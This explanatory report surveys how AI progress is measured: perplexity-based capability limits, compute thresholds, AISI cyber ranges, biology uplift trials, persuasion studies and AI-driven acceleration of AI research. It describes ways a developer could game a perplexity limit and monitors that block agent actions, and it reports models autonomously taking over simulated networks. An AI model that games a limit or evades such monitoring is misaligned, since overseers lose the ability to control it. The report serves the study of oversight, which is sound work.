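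For many monitoring purposes, a ranking is enough. A government could decide to examine every model that scores above 155 without assuming that the step from 150 to 155 equals the one from 145 to 150. Without that assumption, though, it could not treat a five-point margin below a danger level as a fixed amount of safety. It would also need separate tests to show what models at 155 can do, because the score does not correspond to any particular ability.

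### Prediction error

Another way to track progress is to measure how well a model predicts text, which is what developers first train it to do. This first stage is called pretraining, and the model predicts one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs little, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

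perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Each reduction of 0.1 in the average loss cuts perplexity by almost 10%, for example from 7.4 at a loss of 2.0 to 6.7 at a loss of 1.9.

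Developers can compute prediction error on any fresh text without writing an exam, and it can still measure improvement after a model gets every exam question right. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Prediction error cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but the lowest possible error is unknown.

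On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so the quality of the predictor is the thing to track. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these figures must be the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

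### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far the abilities of superintelligence, AI well beyond human level, may exceed those of people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they favour perplexity as the measure and call it the "closest approximation of model IQ". The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

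Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and praised loss as a research tool, such as for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples, which use a composite score that Anthropic calculates internally. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. If that score has the same units as Epoch AI's index, this gap would lift a model from 20% to about 87% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI.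 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

OpenAI's record supports Kaplan on this point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the best time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. Anyone relying on loss alone would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025.

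Part of that flat stretch may be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blog raises the concern that the chart does not correct for the change. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 400. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the average losses per token are 1.6 and 2.0, and the perplexities are 5.0 and 7.4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.4 for both. This removes the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need to use the same test text.

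Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to blend each prediction with 10% random noise. This would raise the loss by about 0.1, from 1.9 to 2.0 for example, without changing which token the model rates most likely, and the company could remove the noise later. Auditors who read the code would probably catch this. Larsen and colleagues worry more about unclear cases, such as a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

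The third drawback is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. He fitted a line to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve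 the pace. The real effect could be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and computing power to other methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold in that situation.

Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways around the limit. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. If a company abandoned the agreement or someone stole the methods, these unused methods could produce a sudden jump in capability. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gains time and the companies could add other measures later.

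The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He had already named progress outside pretraining as a difficulty, along with comparisons between companies, the unknown floor and the lack of a link to tests that someone could act on. Kaplan wants to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The lack of a link to practical tests may be the hardest problem for anyone setting a limit. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so a company cannot know in advance what danger a limit of, say, 0.75 would prevent.

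### Training compute

Benchmarks and perplexity both require a model to test. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is available earlier, because a developer can estimate it from its plans. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

During training, each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, this takes about 18 days.

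Legislators like training compute as a measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, and others can check the figure against its chips, electricity use and bills. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Regulators cannot examine every model, and a compute threshold spares small developers while identifying the projects most likely to reach the frontier. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a threshold helps regulators decide which models to examine more closely, but it cannot establish that a particular model is dangerous.

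Better algorithms make the compute filter less reliable every year, because they reach the same ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses index scores to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls to a third each year. Matching a model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations today would then take 6.7 × 10^24 next year, which is below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, as compute budgets grow, more models that are no longer near the frontier cross the threshold. One METR employee, in a personal comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers perplexity to compute because better pretraining methods lower perplexity even when compute stays the same.

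Reasoning at run time further weakens training compute as an indicator. Models such as o1 reason at length before they answer, and can often solve harder problems when given more computation, which the training total does not include. Changing the set-up around a model can also affect its results, as with Astra, whose two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by almost 30 points for this reason. A user with a large budget may therefore get better results from a model than its developer did in testing, with no change in training compute.

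## Tests of cyber, biological and persuasive ability

Time horizons, composite scores, perplexity and compute describe general ability, and none of them is enough to establish whether a model makes a particular harm easier to cause. Even a high score in the relevant field may be weak evidence, since a biology exam can consist mostly of facts that an attacker could look up without the model.

Evaluators start from a threat. They describe an attacker with certain skills and a goal, list the steps the attacker must take to cause harm, and look for the step where most such attackers fail. Then they test whether the model helps with that step.

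Help with one step of an attack can matter more than help with all the others. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an unaided attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 2% chance of completing the fourth. The attack succeeds about 1.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02). A model that made the first three steps certain would raise the attack's chance of success to 2%, while a model that raised the fourth step's chance to 20% would raise the attack's to about 15%.

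The hard step differs between fields. In computer crime, it is often the many hours of skilled work needed to get from initial access to control of a whole network. In biology, much of the written knowledge is public, so the more likely barrier is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people usually learn from someone beside them in a laboratory. In political persuasion, text has been easy to produce since GPT-2, but it is unclear whether that text changes anyone's mind.

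### Four kinds of evidence

Evaluators use four main kinds of test. Those lower in the table resemble a real attack more closely but generally take more time and money.

| Test | What goes in | What evaluators score | What a high result supports | What a low result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Questions with known answers, often put to experts too | Share correct, compared with experts | The model has the knowledge, so harder tests are worthwhile | The model is unlikely to be much help, if elicitation was serious |
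| Bottleneck task | One hard step on its own, such as finding a flaw in a program | Success, or points on a marking scheme | The model can do this step in isolation | The step probably still needs a skilled person |
| Simulated attack | A goal and an artificial target | Steps completed, and complete successes | The model can link many steps against a target defended this well | The model fails at this budget and with these tools |
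| Uplift trial | People assigned at random to work with or without the model | Difference in success between the groups | The model helps people like these with this task | Any benefit is probably smaller than the trial could detect |

Question sets are the quickest to run, so they suit screening every new model. Of the four kinds of test, only uplift trials measure what a person gains from using a model, but their results soon become outdated. The largest laboratory trial so far ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models.

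### Cyber: from single tasks to whole networks

Much of the public evidence on cyber ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models, often before their release. Its basic test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades the challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. The levels range from novice to expert, with apprentice challenges requiring one to three years in the profession and expert challenges at least ten.

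AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The 50% and 73% figures are not directly comparable, because AISI let models process up to 50 million tokens on the expert tasks and only 2.5 million on the apprentice tasks.

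AISI has also applied METR's time-horizon method to cyber tasks, mostly at 80% success instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is a little under threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend.

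The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI is running out of sufficiently difficult cyber tasks. Only six take an expert 8 hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate horizons only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, they succeed too often for the calculation to work. The cyber horizon therefore now partly measures how much a model can do with few tokens.

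A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can do this, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI found that the average number of steps completed on a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and complete runs of all 32 steps followed within weeks.

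| Reported (2026) | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
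| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Chance alone could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts each. The result on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, is more informative because no model had completed that range before.

Both of the older ranges were weakly defended, and AISI had built a usable route into The Last Ones. Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra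 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

After twelve successes in twelve runs, a true success rate as low as roughly 78% remains plausible, because a model with that rate would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. AISI was more surprised by how the models worked. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027.

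Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of this result. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has a foothold in a network than of whether it can break in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two separately. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result measures their capability rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

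Models still have room to improve on tests that use real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the challenges that Irregular rates as easy, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, so Irregular's ratings were poor predictors of its success on those challenges.

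Access to such abilities depends partly on how soon open-weight models gain them, because users can remove those models' safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from the gap of 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. The gap can be larger than average for the most severe outcomes. In a test described by NIST, the US standards agency, the Chinese model Kimi K3 failed to gain the ability to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models gained it in an average of 20.

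### Biology and chemistry: from exam answers to the laboratory

Models overtook experts on question sets some time ago. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, while by 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%. Other language models graded the answers to these troubleshooting questions, and AISI is still working on ways to check such automatic graders.

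In a harder test, models write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI marks protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory.

These results concern the model alone. To measure how much models help people, AISI compared non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology protocol with others who had only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the models. When success is common, a ratio of odds exaggerates the change in probability. For instance, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4, and odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, which is only 2.7 times as high.

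*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader trial of work done entirely on a computer. The trial gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 did their assigned task under one condition. Participants were about four times as accurate with models as without. Those with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert results.

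In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without an instructor for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks.

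| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with models, relative to internet alone (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Non-experts | Writing a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one (2.8–7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Physical laboratory work | 0.79 times the completion rate (0.24–2.62) |

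In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more completions would have put the model group ahead. The interval for the models' effect runs from a reduction of three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times, so the trial found no benefit but did not rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

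The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the simplest of the three central tasks, against 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a typical task was 1.42 times as likely to succeed with language models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

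*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, citing a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks and little or none in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' explanation is that novices often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one and that text is a poor way to learn a manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences.

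But the novices also failed to get the best available help from the models. In the computer trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them, and in the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Someone with some university training in biology could ask better questions and spot more of the errors, and so might gain more than a novice. Most of these trials have studied novices, so they may miss that larger gain.

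AISI reports from its own unpublished studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for cell culture. Even where heavier use is associated with success, this doesn't establish that the model was the cause, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

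The laboratory trial supports the narrow conclusion that a novice attempting a real project with the models of mid-2025 would probably still have failed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so a real project would be harder for both groups. But a determined team could have more time, more training and newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

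Smaller trials are common and even less conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial with 15 teams, another with 30 experts and a laboratory study of 8 people, none of which found significant uplift. With so few participants, these studies could have missed even a large effect.

Developers still run small trials, because a release decision cannot always wait for a large one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices drew up a plan for a hypothetical biological weapon, and evaluators checked it for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered a single pathogen, and did not produce a statistically significant result. Its most useful feature is that the comparison group used Kimi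 K3 instead of the internet alone, so the result bore on Beam's marginal risk. A model can provide large uplift over the internet but almost none over a rival model.

### Persuasion: measuring a change of mind

Persuasion experiments measure whether a model changes people's views, whereas the tests of GPT-2 measured whether readers found its text credible. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, talk with a model that argues for one side and then rate the statement again. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their answers and those of a control group.

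*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which AISI published in the journal Science in December 2025, is probably the largest such study. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points out of 100, and they estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by about 16. Among participants surveyed again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. A lasting shift of a few points is still substantial for one short conversation.

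Larger models were more persuasive, but further training to persuade made more difference than size, and a small open-source model trained this way could rival a much larger one. Monitoring based on general scores and training compute would miss the risk from such a model. Instructing a model to fill the conversation with checkable facts was the most effective strategy, but it also made the model's claims less accurate.

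These experiments measure the effect of a conversation on people who have already agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. A campaign must first get voters to start a conversation, and busy voters are harder to reach than study participants. Its opponents may also be running chatbots. People can also shift on a scale of agreement without changing their vote.

A second set of studies looked at people who seek out political information themselves. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials, using a chatbot and searching the internet increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in false information by almost the same amount. AISI cautions that other studies have found otherwise. These results are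 compatible with those of the first set of studies, because those studies tested models that had been told to persuade.

### Whether the tests overstate or understate the danger

The main objection to all these tests is that real attacks need more than a model. AISI's early ranges had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, and they began after the attacker had gained access. Zero Energy added automatic defences but still had nobody watching. Someone attacking a real company has to stay unnoticed and then turn access into money or damage. By this argument, success in a range is weak evidence of how much harm will follow.

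Evaluators seldom try as hard as a determined attacker would, and AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, and an attacker with enough money could do the same without technical skill. In another experiment, two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around a model raised its success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up needed only about 13% as many tokens to match the performance of the unimproved one. AISI also often cannot train the models it tests any further, whereas someone with an open-weight model could.

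Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different conclusions. Weak elicitation is a reason to distrust a model's failures on a test, but not its successes. When a test has no defenders, a success still shows that the model can do the tested steps, but it should not be treated as a forecast of harm. The successes on Zero Energy are therefore strong evidence that two models can take over a moderately defended network from a foothold, but weak evidence that they could do the same to a company whose security team responds within minutes. AISI plans to test this directly on ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

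The laboratory trial is harder to interpret because both problems affect it. The participants used the models poorly, which could hide a benefit, and they worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, which made the whole project look easier than it is.

Success on a bottleneck task also changes what evaluators need to test next. In the four-step attack example, a model that raised the hard step's success rate from 2% to 90% would raise the chance of overall success to about 66%, and no single step would then be the main obstacle. For computer crime, the remaining obstacles may be avoiding detection and using stolen access, neither of which AISI's ranges have yet measured.

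## How much AI speeds up AI research

Tests of hacking or laboratory skill measure what a model can do at one moment. How soon a stronger model follows depends on how fast its developer works, and AI now does much of that work. If AI makes the work faster, every other indicator rises faster, and there is less time to prepare after an alert threshold is crossed (six months instead of a year if the pace doubles).

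*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, cites economic models in which automated AI research produces many years of progress in months. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached this point, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

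### Share of work, speed of a task and speed of progress

Claims about AI research often mix up the share of the work that AI does, how much faster it makes a task, and how much faster models improve overall. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project gets. A ten-day project might involve five days of writing code and five of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half a day and the project takes 5.5 days, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

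| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

People do more of a task when it takes less time, but the formula assumes that their mix of work stays the same. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. The extra experiments are presumably less valuable on average than the ones people would have run anyway, so counting experiments exaggerates the gain.

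Counts of code have the same problem. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and the company's typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the code's quality. But in a July 2026 essay listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

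Speedups on single tasks can be much larger. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task has a fixed goal and automatic checks, so it covers the part of research that AI does best.

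In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold estimate and explains that, taken literally, it would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

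There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a trial from early 2025 in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 20%. Today's agents are far stronger, so that result is no guide to the present speedup, and METR considers the data from its follow-up trial unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

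### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a more systematic approach in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It sets out three measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

For the first measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated the work was on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works alone). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level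 instruction and people only supervise.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90%, and did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

A modest improvement can move many tasks at once across the line between collaborating and leading if they were just below it, so the rise does not mean that Claude became 26 times more useful in six months. Claude also graded Claude's work. A constant bias in the grading would distort the level more than the trend, but a grader that changes between measurements could distort both.

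No one can convert the 26% figure into a speedup. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work it does not lead, or lower, because people still spend time supervising.

The second measure covers two kinds of oversight. One system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about 0.002%, or one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the system misses many harmful ones. Finding out which would require testing the system on known bad actions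 mixed in with harmless ones.

For the third measure, Anthropic recorded how it divided computing power between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. That week may not be typical, since one large training run can change the proportions. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so its share does not directly measure how much effort goes into it.

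### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures gives the speed of overall progress, which METR tried to estimate from inside Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to try them. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

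In findings published on 5 November, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is a judgement based on all the evidence, unlike the statistical interval for the benchmark scores.

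| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent rate as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9, the ratio of the recent rate to the earlier one, gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period.

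Unreleased models were important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in scores when Mythos arrived, with scores otherwise rising at the old rate. The newer internal models make a jump alone less plausible. But dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well. If that is right, part of the apparent doubling was a one-time gain.

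The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. "Twice as fast" therefore depends partly on how the analyst spaces the scale, as Lewis's objection to such indices would predict.

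The lower figure for all developers also has more than one possible explanation. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the effects multiply, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also takes an estimate of about 1.7 from METR's results.

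The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR has not published the reasons for its figure.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

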